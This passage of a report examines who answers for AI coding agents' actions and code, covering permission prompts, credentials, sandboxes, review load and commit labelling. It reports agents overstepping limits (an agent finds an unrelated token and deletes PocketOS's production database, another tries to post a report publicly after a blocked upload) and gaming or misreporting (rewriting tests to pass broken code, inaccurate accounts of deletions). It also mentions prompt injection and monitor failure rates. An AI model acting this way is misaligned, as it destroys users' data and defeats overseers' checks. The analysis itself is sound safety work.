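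In the first round, participants found and fixed the silent fault in 10 of 36 cases. The researchers then showed everyone how their solutions had performed, and in the second round participants fixed 18 of 35 silent faults. Seeing the results may have made them more careful, but so may practice, since there was no comparison group. Their confidence barely changed, so they still had little sense of when they had missed something. For 34 of the 43 silent faults they missed across both rounds, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

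Any extra care may also wear off quickly. When a silent fault came straight after a task with failed checks, participants caught it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Still, a manager who sees careful reviews in the week after an outage shouldn't assume they will continue. Wilkins similarly notes that most experiments on accountability have been short and that nobody knows how long its effects last.

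Skill mattered as well as care. Participants who rated themselves advanced in Python resolved 57% of the silent faults, compared with 17% for beginners, although these groups had only seven and six people. People who often delegated to AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. Participants spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they resolved the fault (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), but part of that time presumably went on fixing it. Some participants who missed faults had run only generic checks, and others had seen evidence of the fault and misread it. A stronger sense of ownership might have made them spend longer, but they still wouldn't have known which test to run.

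Dissanayake and colleagues didn't vary accountability, so their experiment can't show whether it would have helped. *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. Twenty computer science students worked on programming problems with an AI assistant, sometimes alone and sometimes with another student. They relied significantly less on AI-written code when they had a human partner. Students said knowing their partner could see how they used the AI encouraged them to use it more responsibly. They felt most responsible for understanding its suggestions when the pair shared one assistant.

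A partner resembles Tetlock's helpful audience, because they are present before the decision and might ask about anything. But a partner also supplies ideas and writes code, which leaves less for the AI to do. The researchers also measured how much students relied on the AI rather than how many of its faults they missed. A company can't give every engineer a permanent partner without losing much of the time that delegation saves.

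The percentages from the cockpit experiments don't transfer to software. Even within the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of silent faults that people resolved ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. More importantly, a student in the simulator could catch the aid's mistake by glancing at a gauge that was always right. An engineer has no such gauge and has to work out what could go wrong, then build a test for it, so accountability that works by making people look will probably achieve less with code. But engineers usually have more than the ten seconds that students had to respond to a gauge, and they can ask a colleague.

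The tendency to trust an aid when it reports nothing does seem to carry over to programmers. The students missed events that the aid hadn't announced, and the programmers missed faults that the checks hadn't caught, though both groups knew the aids were fallible.

### What ownership alone can achieve

A company that tells engineers "you own what you ship" and changes nothing else is doing roughly what Kupfer and colleagues did when they told people they were responsible. The company will know whom to ask after a failure, which is useful. Engineers who come to feel accountable may also work more carefully, though the pilot study suggests that announcing a rule isn't enough to make them feel that way. The company shouldn't count on fewer faults getting through. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), writing about American intelligence agencies, called accountability "more mantra than panacea", which seems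 a fair description of an ownership rule without time, training or questions to support it.

The easiest addition is probably to show engineers the faults that their colleagues recently missed in agents' work. Kupfer's participants checked more when they were warned about errors, and participants in Skitka's simulator made fewer commission errors after training about errors. The examples need to be specific and recent, because agents change and engineers who have learned last year's faults may miss new ones.

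A company could also choose a few changes to important systems at random each week and have an engineer from another team ask about them before approval. This would come close to the conditions Tetlock recommends, but it would take time, and people would learn to predict the questions if the same person always asked them. It might also seem unfair to judge engineers by standards they can't see, since the Software Engineering Code requires managers to explain a standard before holding anyone to it. The company could address this by telling engineers that they must be able to explain their changes, while keeping the specific questions private.

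Random questioning could still fail with coding agents, because the experiments behind Tetlock's advice mostly tested human judgement without automation. A company with enough teams could try it in half of them for a few months and count the faults each half misses.

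## Granting permissions and approving an agent's actions

A reviewer can only ask about what is in a proposed change. If the agent that wrote the online shop's payment retries had also emptied a database table it mistook for test data, the pull request would show only the retry code, and the reviewer could reasonably approve it. Somebody has to answer for what an agent does as well as what it writes, and that can't be the reviewer, who sees the change only after the agent has acted.

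Action approval requires the engineer to allow or refuse each command. In practice, this consent is often a very weak basis for assigning responsibility, even though it comes from a named person and covers a particular act.

### Careful code review and unread approvals

Wu and colleagues surveyed developers in August and September 2026, partly to see whether people who are careful with an agent's code are also careful with its actions. They recruited through social media, mainly LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. They kept 203 of 583 submissions, dropping 251 because the respondent finished too quickly. Most of the other exclusions were for incomplete answers, failed attention checks or duplication.

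About half of the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents, a difference that could easily be chance. People who inspected diffs, the line-by-line comparisons of old and new code, were a partial exception, because they were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to production settings without reading them. Of the seven types of action in the survey, respondents were most likely to approve access to the internet or outside tools without close review (36% often did) and least likely to do so for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%).

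Wu and colleagues found that higher agent autonomy went with more frequent unread approval in 48 of the 77 combinations of activity and action type they tested. It didn't go with greater use of safeguards in any of them. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action unread, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. In Kupfer's experiment, by contrast, a warning about errors made people check more. But Kupfer's team assigned the warning at random, whereas the developers who had heard of a problem may differ from the others in ways the survey didn't measure.

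The 61% is not an error rate, because approving a familiar command at a glance is often sensible. All of these figures are also self-reports from people who chose to take part. Wu and colleagues set their main speed cut-off for excluding respondents after looking at the completion times. This matters less because the main findings were in the same direction among the Prolific respondents, none of whom the cut-off excluded.

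The survey also asked what would make developers grant more autonomy. Of 175 usable answers, 66% asked for more reliable work, and 59% asked for limits on what the agent can do, a clear view of what it is doing, or a way to undo what it has done. One respondent would give an agent broad freedom if it were difficult for it "to create a large, silent failure". Approval prompts do little to prevent such a failure if nobody reads them.

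### How often people say yes

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. The high approval rate for prompts doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless, and people may reject a plan because they prefer another design.

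Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers to work with the agent in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A program that judged the same commands blocked 89% of them.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with that program, which it calls auto mode, so it had an interest in human approval doing badly. The testers also weren't risking their own databases, so an engineer working on a live system would probably catch more than 13.6%, though nobody has shown how many more. The decline over a session fits *approval fatigue*, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people ceasing to pay close attention to what they approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026),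 a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, because people may be approving out of habit or a need to keep moving.

Permission prompts are partly to blame for poor user review. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts show a raw command on a single line, which tells the user very little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions to run automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. One example is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

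An engineer who approves a plainly worded request to delete the live database should be held accountable for it. If the dangerous command appeared in the sixtieth cryptic prompt of the afternoon, more of the blame belongs to whoever chose to rely on so many prompts as a safeguard. Decisions made before the agent starts matter more, and several of them aren't the delegating engineer's to make.

### Whose credentials the agent uses

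A credential proves to a system that a request is allowed. It can be a password or a *token*, a long string that a program sends instead of a password. OWASP, a software security nonprofit, warns in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that many developers run agents with all of the developer's own permissions. It recommends giving agents short-lived credentials that cover only the current task, and blocking access to production credentials from development environments. This applies *least privilege*, an old security rule that gives each person or program only the access its work requires. An agent writing the payment retries needs to read the shop's code, edit a copy and run the tests, but it doesn't need to log in to the live database.

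The platform team should answer for an agent's default permissions, because most engineers use whatever access comes with the tool. Such a default contributed to Amazon's Kiro outage, where the permissions were broader than expected. The delegating engineer should answer for lending an agent their own wider access when a narrower credential was available. But if getting that credential takes three days because the platform team is understaffed, nearly everyone will lend their own access, and the manager who left the team short of people should share responsibility.

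### What the agent can reach

Giving an agent a narrow credential doesn't help if it can read a file that contains a broader one. Agents also look for another route when one is blocked. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that they are designed to do this after a user denies a request, and that an agent can stay within its permissions while going well beyond its task. Anthropic describes a case at its own offices in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode stopped it. Outsiders can also exploit an agent's access by hiding instructions in a bug report or web page that the agent will read.

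The usual safeguard is a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where the agent can reach only certain files and network addresses. The platform team should be accountable for whether the sandbox enforces those limits. The delegating engineer should be accountable for what they put inside it, so a password left in the project folder is the engineer's lapse, provided somebody had told them that the agent reads everything there. Sandboxes need upkeep because each new tool an agent needs requires another setting. If a team isn't given time for this, its engineers will end up switching the sandbox off.

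### Which acts need a second person

If people refuse fewer dangerous commands as they see more prompts, a company should ask them to approve fewer actions. Good candidates for a prompt are actions that destroy data, change who has access, or alter a live system. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Anthropic is confident in auto mode but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

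When an agent's action needs approval, someone other than the delegating engineer should give it, because by then that engineer wants the task finished. The approver needs to see what the action would affect and whether anyone could reverse it, which the command alone doesn't show. The approver is accountable for the approval, while the manager is accountable for the list of actions that need approval and for making sure that someone with the right knowledge is available to give it.

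A program may also approve an agent's actions. Auto mode, which works this way, has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans since August 2026, but administrators can choose a different setting for their whole organisation. Keeping the default is therefore also a decision, and a platform team should be ready to defend it. That is easy enough for routine commands but would be much harder for deleting customer records, because the program let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's own test.

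### What can be undone

Approval matters less when a mistake is easy to reverse. A company can delay every deletion by two days, keep backups that the agent's credentials can't access, and practise restoring them. Unlike an approval prompt, these safeguards don't depend on anybody paying attention at the right moment. The platform team is responsible for them, and the manager has to fund them.

Some mistakes can't be fully undone. A team can replace an exposed password, but it can't take back customer records that someone has already read by using it. Protecting secrets and personal data therefore depends mainly on the earlier decisions about which credentials the agent gets and what it can access.

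### Reading the plan before applying it

Unlike most commands, infrastructure-as-code tools let people preview a change. In Terraform, the most widely used of these tools, the command `terraform plan` compares the configuration files with the *state file*, Terraform's record of what it has already built, and lists what it would create, change or destroy. The live system doesn't change until somebody runs `terraform apply`. A reviewer who would never decode a long command can still notice "1 to destroy" in the plan and ask what would be destroyed.

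Separating planning from execution protects a team only if a person reads the plan before it is carried out. Alexey Grigorev let his agent do both, and it erased the database of an online course platform. According to his account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), the first clue was a long list of new resources, even though the infrastructure already existed. The state file was still on an old computer, so Terraform had no record of that infrastructure. Grigorev stopped the agent partway through and asked it to remove the duplicates. He then copied the old files across and didn't notice the agent start using the old state file. As a result, when the agent ran `terraform destroy`, the command applied to the real course platform.

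The agent had told Grigorev that destroying the resources through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler", which he found logical. This would have been true with the right state file. He now reads every plan and runs the commands himself. In a larger team, the engineer who applies a plan should be accountable for reading it, and the platform team should ensure that the approved plan is the one that runs.

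### Unsafe rules in agent-written configurations

Some dangerous changes appear in the code in plain sight, but a reader has to know what they mean. This Terraform rule opens port 22, which administrators use to log in to a server remotely:

```
ingress {
  from_port   = 22
  to_port     = 22
  protocol    = "tcp"
  cidr_blocks = ["0.0.0.0/0"]
}
```

The last setting controls who may connect, and `0.0.0.0/0` allows every IPv4 address. A safer rule would allow only the company's own network. The two rules differ by a few characters, and the server works equally well with either, so a test of whether it runs won't catch the mistake. Another common fault is giving a program administrator rights when it only needs to do one small thing. *TerraProbe* (2026) cites a survey that found this in 84.5% of the Terraform repositories examined.

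Shaw (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested whether models write less secure infrastructure code than people do. Twelve model configurations wrote code for 100 scenarios, and three security scanners checked it and 634 templates written by people. Among files of similar size, the models' code drew between 3.2 and 3.9 times as many warnings per resource as the human-written templates. The gap was widest for the simplest files and almost disappeared for those with twenty or more resources.

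Of the 100 prompts, 52 explicitly asked for something insecure, such as a server with an open login port, so a model that complied was following instructions. Without those prompts, every configuration still did worse than the human baseline, by a factor of at least 2.4. Only 15 prompts didn't mention security at all, and for those the ratio was either 4.0 or 2.5, depending on who classified them. Shaw therefore doesn't claim to have measured what models do by default. The models also had only one attempt, whereas an agent can run a scanner and correct its work. Several of the models tested are now well behind the best available.

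A study of real projects is less alarming, but its comparison of agents and people didn't cover security. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, studied 349,156 infrastructure pull requests. In 2,645 matched pairs, agents and people introduced wasteful or hard-to-maintain settings at almost the same rate (10.4% and 10.3%). But agents' pull requests were about four times larger than people's, which makes a bad line easier to miss.

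Shaw's distinction between prompts helps assign responsibility. If the engineer asked for an open port, the engineer is responsible for it, even though the agent wrote the rule. If the prompt included no instructions about access and the agent opened the port anyway, the engineer should still have caught it in the plan, but the platform team could have prevented it for everyone with a scanner that rejects any rule opening port 22 to the world. The scanner also needs some supervision, because a model asked to clear a warning may produce a repair that only appears to fix the flaw.

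### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. PocketOS's founder published an account the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), and the company that hosted the data soon published its own (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

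The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the system, when a credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a *volume*, the disk space where the host, Railway, keeps a customer's data. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent Railway a single command. This deleted the production database in nine seconds, and seemed to delete the backups too. When people arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of who they were.

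When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also listed the rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands that nobody had requested. An agent's explanation of its own acts needs checking like any other, though Crane treats this one as a confession. A user whose database Replit's agent had wiped the previous July told Fortune (2025) that they should have challenged the agent's account of the deletion, because it was wrong. Crane rightly concludes from the broken rules that written instructions to a model are advice and can't replace a control that blocks the act.

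Railway could have prevented the most damage. Its dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but deletions requested by a program took effect at once. Abdelwahab concedes this, and Railway has since added the delay for programs as well. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the token. Crane had created it to manage web addresses and says that Railway's tokens can't be restricted. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the process didn't make clear which to choose and that the easiest option gave too much access. On either account, a customer could easily have ended up with a token that gave access to everything.

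PocketOS could have prevented some of it. It left a powerful token where an agent could read it, and it relied on backups that would disappear with the volume, according to Railway's documentation as Crane quotes it. Crane calls that line buried, which may be fair, but a company whose customers can't operate without its data should have kept a recent copy elsewhere. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, but by Crane's account they didn't stop this one.

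Whoever gave the agent its task could have done very little once it was running. Nine seconds isn't long enough to intervene, and Crane says that nobody at PocketOS knew what the token could do. Most of the blame therefore lies with earlier decisions about the token, the backups and the missing delay. In a larger company, a platform team would make those decisions, but Crane had created the token personally, and a firm that small may not have a platform team.

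Railway later recovered the data from its own systems, as Tom's Hardware also reported. By then Crane had spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

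## Reviewing an agent's code before it is merged

A pull request changes nothing until somebody merges it, unlike a command that an agent runs at once. A team can therefore catch a fault before the merge if someone with enough time and knowledge examines the change. Companies relied on code review long before they had coding agents, although most review comments weren't about bugs.

### What review caught before agents

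In 1976 Michael Fagan described formal inspections at IBM, in which people with fixed roles met in person and worked through checklists. He reported that inspections could find up to 80% of errors before testing. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces how the industry then gave up much of this rigour for speed. A later study found that inspectors spotted most defects while preparing alone, which made the meetings look unnecessary, and pull requests eventually replaced them.

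Farrag and Saber collect figures on these quicker reviews. The figures are now historical, but they give an idea of what a team could expect when one colleague read another's code. At Microsoft, Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments into nine categories. Code improvements made up 29% of the comments, while defects came fourth with 14%. Another study found that about 15% of comments concerned possible defects and at least 50% concerned maintainability (how easily people can change the code later). At Google, over 80% of changes went through at most one round of comments, and 70% entered the shared code within 24 hours of the author sending them out.

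A small share of comments can still matter, since one comment can prevent an outage. McIntosh and colleagues instead studied defects after release in the open-source projects Qt, VTK and ITK. Components had more defects when few people had taken part in reviewing their changes, or when reviewers had approved changes without discussion. This is a correlation, and neglected components may have had other problems, but it is still a reason to worry when reviews become a formality.

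### More changes and less reason to trust them

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries. About 78% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. Reviewers already had little time. Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2026), in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, asked 100 developers at five companies how long they spent on review, and the median answer was about three hours a week.

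Pull requests may also be getting larger, though the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that their number is increasing. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026), a practitioner's guide, cites figures that Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers as their teams moved from low to high AI use. Pull requests grew by 51% on average, and the median review took more than five times as long. Faros sells into this market, so it gains if companies worry about review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers disagree about whether agents' pull requests are larger or smaller than people's.

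Evidence on how much code is merged without review also conflicts. Faros reported a 31% rise in pull requests merged with no review. But in public GitHub projects, Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent pull requests without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human work. They warn that such results can reverse depending on whether the developer who ran the agent counts as a reviewer. That developer was the only person to examine 40% of agents' pull requests, while 22% of human ones lacked an independent reviewer. For accountability, the delegating engineer's review shouldn't count as the second check, because that engineer is in the author's position and is the person who most wants the change finished.

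Reviewers also say they want different evidence for an agent's change than for a colleague's. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, report further answers from what appear to be the same 239 people, so the two papers amount to one survey. For a colleague's change, the most common ground for approval was tests that cover the risky behaviour (41%), followed by the reviewer's own reasoning through the critical cases (29%). For AI-written changes, 55% chose their own reasoning and 24% chose tests. If one part was probably fine but they couldn't verify it in time, 19% would block a colleague's change until somebody resolved the doubt, compared with 44% for an AI-written one. Unclear ownership was a reason to stop reviewing for 15% when a person wrote the change and 29% when AI did.

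People may be less strict in practice than they say they are. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to accept or reject proposed code labelled as written by a person or by AI. The label had no clear effect on their decisions, but more complex code led them to accept more incorrect changes.

Working through the critical cases takes time, and reviewers now have more changes to review. To explain how this affects their work, Agarwal and colleagues gathered 38,709 articles and Reddit threads, used a language model to label the claims in a sample of 3,100, and worked out by hand how the claims fit together. In their theory, a heavier load makes reviewers read less closely, so they catch less. Polished code makes this worse by making them less wary, while suspicion of AI makes them read more closely. Shallow reading also means the team learns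 less about its own software, which makes its next reviews worse. One practitioner wrote that "nobody owns" logic that no human has deeply reviewed.

That is plausible, and it fits the older finding about thin review. But Agarwal and colleagues present it as a theory for others to test. They built it from sources that overrepresent vocal early adopters and include vendors' advocacy. Even a large number of opinions doesn't show that the mechanism works as people describe.

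### What reviewing agents catch and miss

If people can't keep up, companies can have agents review the code too. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on real bugs. The researchers traced 1,000 bugs in 98 open-source projects to the pull requests that introduced them. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the merge, and the other half had surfaced later. The researchers then had agents review the original pull requests without telling them there was a bug to find.

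The best agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs when only its top five comments were counted. Each change took it about ten minutes to review and cost $2.97. A model released five months earlier identified 47.7%, and newer models have come out since, so today's best agents probably do better.

The agent found 64% of the bugs that had got past the original process, which is a strong argument for using one. It also missed a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, so a team that replaced its reviewers with the agent would miss some bugs it now catches. Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the agent together would catch 82.1%, compared with 50% for people alone. The 50% comes from how they built the benchmark, and the 82.1% assumes that reviewers would still catch everything they caught before, even with an agent commenting alongside them.

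Yang and colleagues summarise an earlier controlled study of expert developers that gives a reason to doubt that assumption. Machine-written reviews drew the developers' attention to particular places in the code. With these reviews, they found more minor issues, but the number of serious issues they found did not increase. They neither saved time nor felt more confident. The study predates the best agents in the benchmark, and better comments might direct reviewers to more useful parts of the code. Even so, reviewers who start from a list of issues may never look for others themselves.

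Reviewing agents also have weaknesses relevant to the online shop. They did worse on large changes and on changes that mixed several kinds of file. The odds of catching a bug were about half as high in a pull request that fixed another bug, and 2.6 times as high when the fault was visible in the changed lines. The shop's retry code was a bug fix, and whether it charged people twice depended partly on how an outside payment provider behaved. A good agent might still have asked about double charges, a well-known danger of retrying payments, but it couldn't have learned from the code how late this provider sometimes confirms a payment.

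Performance fell by up to 25.5% on one large company's private code, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project. The six strongest models opened the faulty file in 96% of runs but correctly diagnosed the bug in only 56%, so most failures came after the agent had opened the right file. Across all the models, agents spent about 8% of their steps running code and most of the rest reading and searching. In one case every model endorsed a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both described what it was supposed to do. A reviewing agent may therefore treat a coding agent's confident description of its own faulty code as evidence that the code is correct.

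### Dividing the work between engineer and reviewer

Rahman and colleagues use the term *reviewability debt* for the work a reviewer has to do when a change arrives without a reason, convincing tests or a clear owner. The delegating engineer can usually do this work more easily because they know what they asked for and why, so a fair procedure begins before the reviewer is involved.

The engineer reads the whole change, starting with any tests the agent altered. Osmani warns that an agent may break some behaviour and then rewrite the test to accept the broken version. If the agent has edited 200 tests, a passing result means little until somebody has read the edits.

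Next, the engineer supplies evidence that the change works, chosen according to what could go wrong. For a database change, reviewers in the survey wanted a trial run and a plan for reversing the change. For the payment retries, the most useful evidence would be a test in which the provider takes the money but confirms late, along with the test's result. The engineer should also write the description personally. About 65% of the survey's respondents put off reviewing AI-written changes with vague, generic descriptions, the most common reason they gave for delay.

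The engineer also keeps the change small enough to understand. The shop's agent edited the payment code and the network timeout in one pull request, although the two edits carry different risks and may need different reviewers. Splitting them would have taken the engineer a few minutes. Half of the respondents said they defer very large AI-written changes that nobody has split up.

The reviewer then reads the task and thinks about how the change could fail before looking at any comments from a reviewing agent. This order is a precaution based on the controlled study, which didn't test the order itself. After reading the code, the reviewer approves or declines it and adds a sentence or two about what they checked. For the shop, the reviewer might write, "I read the retry logic and the new tests. I didn't run them, and I don't know how the provider behaves when it is slow."

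An approval looks the same whether the review took two minutes or an hour. A statement of what the reviewer checked gives whoever merges the change a chance to fill any gaps before merging. It is also useful as a record after a failure. Such statements could easily turn into boilerplate, especially if an agent writes them. Asking reviewers to name the files they read or the cases they considered would help. Thanking reviewers who admit to gaps would also help, because they will stop mentioning them if people respond by complaining about delay.

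### Who answers when a bug gets through

Osmani argues that whoever clicks "merge" owns the change, because nobody can page a model at three in the morning to fix it. This rule makes a specific person responsible, but on some teams the choice of person is almost arbitrary. The engineer may merge one day and the reviewer the next, and at some companies software merges every approved change. It makes more sense to hold each person responsible for the work they did.

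The delegating engineer should answer for the bug by explaining how it got into the change and why their evidence didn't reveal it. A colleague's approval doesn't transfer that duty. The reviewer should answer for the decision to approve and for the truth of their statement. Claiming to have worked through late confirmations without having done so is a serious fault, even if the payment code turns out to be fine.

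Suppose instead that the reviewer wrote that they hadn't considered late confirmations, and the engineer merged the change anyway. The engineer then took a known risk and has to defend that choice, but the reviewer still has to explain why they approved a payment change with that gap instead of declining it. If the engineer reported a test they never ran, most of the blame is theirs, because a reviewer can't repeat every test and is entitled to believe a colleague's plain statement unless something looks wrong.

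Sometimes the engineer and the reviewer will both have done what they said and still missed the bug, which alone doesn't prove carelessness. The programmers Dissanayake and colleagues tested missed many faults even though they knew the automated checks were incomplete. In such a case, the engineer and the reviewer owe an explanation but may not deserve blame. If the reviewer had a few minutes for a change that needed an hour, and had no real chance to decline it, the manager has the most to explain.

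### Thirty reviewer hours for 150 changes

An approval can quickly lose its meaning if agents increase the number of changes but the team's review time stays the same. Suppose ten engineers each spend three hours a week on review, the median in the survey by Dorner and colleagues, for a total of 30 hours. Before they use agents, they review 60 changes a week, which allows 30 minutes for each. If delegating to agents raises the number to 150, they have 12 minutes for each.

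The median pull request in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues had 189 changed lines. A reviewer would need to read about six lines a minute to finish it in 30 minutes, or about 16 lines a minute to finish in 12. If the shop's changes also grew by the 51% that Faros reported, the reviewer with 12 minutes would need to read about 24 lines a minute, with no time to open another file or run anything.

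After 12 minutes on a change of that size, a reviewer can honestly say that it appears to match its description and that the automated checks passed, but probably not that they have worked through the critical cases. Most respondents wanted evidence from those cases before approving AI-written code, so the team would still be approving changes, but without the main basis for doing so.

The shop could keep the old standard by finding 75 hours a week, or 7.5 hours per engineer. This is less extravagant than it sounds, because the agents have presumably saved those engineers time on writing code. However, practitioners in the analysis by Agarwal and colleagues describe long stretches of reviewing AI-written code as draining, so the last few hours might not be worth much. The shop could also limit how many changes each engineer may have waiting, as some of the survey's respondents proposed. If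 it does neither, it has to decide which changes deserve the 30 hours:

| Type of change | Number a week | Reviewer time | Total | What the reviewer can vouch for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments, customer data or access rules | 20 | 45 minutes each | 15 hours | They read all of it, compared it with the task and worked through the main ways it could fail |
| Ordinary features and fixes | 50 | 15 minutes each | 12.5 hours | They read the main logic and the altered tests, and relied on the engineer's evidence for the rest |
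| Routine changes | 80 | 15 minutes each for 10 chosen at random | 2.5 hours | The 10 they read, at the same depth as an ordinary change, and nothing about the other 70 |

The 70 unread changes should be merged without a reviewer's approval, because naming an approver would create a moral crumple zone, in which that person takes the blame for changes they never read. The delegating engineers answer for those changes, and the manager answers for the decision to merge them with only automated checks. The manager also has to make sure that changes are classed as routine because they could do little harm, not because they look routine.

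Reading a random sample does little to stop a particular bad change, but it soon reveals whether the category is safe. Suppose that 8 of the 80 routine changes contain a serious fault that a 15-minute reading would reveal. The chance that a random 10 include none of the 8 is

(72/80) × (71/79) × … × (63/71) ≈ 0.33

so the team has about a 67% chance of finding at least one in the first week. If the rate stays the same for four weeks, the chance of finding none falls to about 1%. The sample would be much slower to reveal a rarer fault, and it would never reveal one that takes longer than 15 minutes to see.

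### Agents reviewing other agents' code

An agent could review all 150 changes for about $450 a week at the benchmark's prices. That is far cheaper than another 45 hours of engineers' time, and the agent would read the thirtieth change as carefully as the first. Many changes would otherwise get no real review. Osmani reports that after Anthropic introduced its own reviewing agent, the share of its pull requests that received a substantive review rose from 16% to 54%. Anthropic sells such a tool, but an increase is unsurprising.

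The delegating engineer should deal with the review agent's comments before asking a colleague to look at the change. The best agent in the benchmark wrote about six comments per change, which would give the shop more than 900 a week. If judging each one took a minute, that would take over 15 hours, half of the team's review time. The comments are about the engineer's own change, and a colleague who never sees the minor ones can't be distracted by them.

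A bigger problem arises when agents write and approve a change with no person involved. Models learn from similar material and may share blind spots, particularly if they come from the same company. One developer told Dorner and colleagues that "the AI doesn't catch the mistake because it generated it". Osmani recommends using review tools that differ from each other, and describes an engineer who ran four of them on 146 pull requests. Of the 617 places the tools flagged, 93% were flagged by only one tool and none by all four.

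This shows that the tools' comments differ, but not that they find different real bugs, because many of the comments may have been trivial or wrong. Yang and colleagues tested the idea on known bugs by pooling three reviews of each change. Three reviews by different models caught no more bugs than three by the same model. Both approaches beat a single review by only a few percentage points and cost more than three times as much. Asking a single model to be more comprehensive did better on average for about the same price, although it barely helped the strongest model. Using different models may help in other arrangements, but a company shouldn't treat agreement between two vendors' models as independent confirmation.

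Using a different model also can't supply a requirement that nobody wrote down, such as never charging a customer twice. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents should review alone only when a change is narrow and would do little harm if it failed. For anything more consequential, they want an accountable person to make the final decision. That seems right for now, though the boundary should move as agents improve. A company can find its own boundary by testing agents on its own past bugs.

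Teams of agents can also divide responsibility badly. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) reports that the safe behaviour a model learns in training doesn't automatically carry over to a team of its copies. One apparent cause was diffusion of responsibility, which Skitka's team also suspected in people who shared a task with an automated aid. Naming one agent as safety lead and giving the whole team a written safety specification brought the team's behaviour back to that of a single agent.

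The experiments used only Anthropic's Claude models and measured how safely the agents behaved, not how many bugs they caught. Applying the result to code review is therefore a guess, but it is easy to try. The shop could give one of the three agents the specific job of looking for any way a customer might pay twice, instead of telling all three to be careful.

An agent can't be held accountable for the result, even if it is named safety lead. A person has to write the specification, decide which changes the agents may approve, and explain those choices if the code charges customers twice.

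## Recording who decided and who checked

By the time somebody asks why the shop's retry code went live, the engineer who delegated it may have forgotten the details and the reviewer may have left the company, so the inquiry depends on records. Git, which most teams use to store code, and GitHub, where many of them review it, keep a lot of records automatically. These are good evidence of which lines changed and which account acted, but much weaker evidence of who made a decision or checked it.

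### What commits, labels and signatures show

A *commit* is a saved set of changes with an author's name, a date and a message. An inquiry can use commits to find the exact lines that charged customers twice and the account that saved them. It is harder to tell whether an agent wrote those lines, partly because vendors label agents' work differently. Farrag and Saber report that GitHub lists its Copilot agent as the author and the engineer as co-author, while Claude Code by default adds the model as a co-author. A search of only the author field would therefore miss Claude Code's commits.

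Agents' work often carries no label identifying it as theirs. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agent or Human?* that Claude Code lets users replace its label with any text, and Cursor lets them turn its label off. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a mathematics project in which language models generated all the formal code, yet only 788 of its 2,778 commits (28%) carried an agent's name. Early in the project, agents committed their work under people's accounts.

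Software can't reliably restore the missing labels afterwards. Horikawa's team collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 projects, removed the labels, and trained programs to recognise the agents' work. Agents had signed about 6% of the recent commits, and at most a third of the commits that the best detector flagged. Some of the apparent false alarms may also have been agents' work, because the researchers had to count unlabelled commits as human. Much of the signal came from the size of the change and the length of the message, which was typically 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for people. An engineer could remove a good part of that signal by writing a shorter message. A company that wants to know which changes agents wrote therefore has to record this at the time of the commit.

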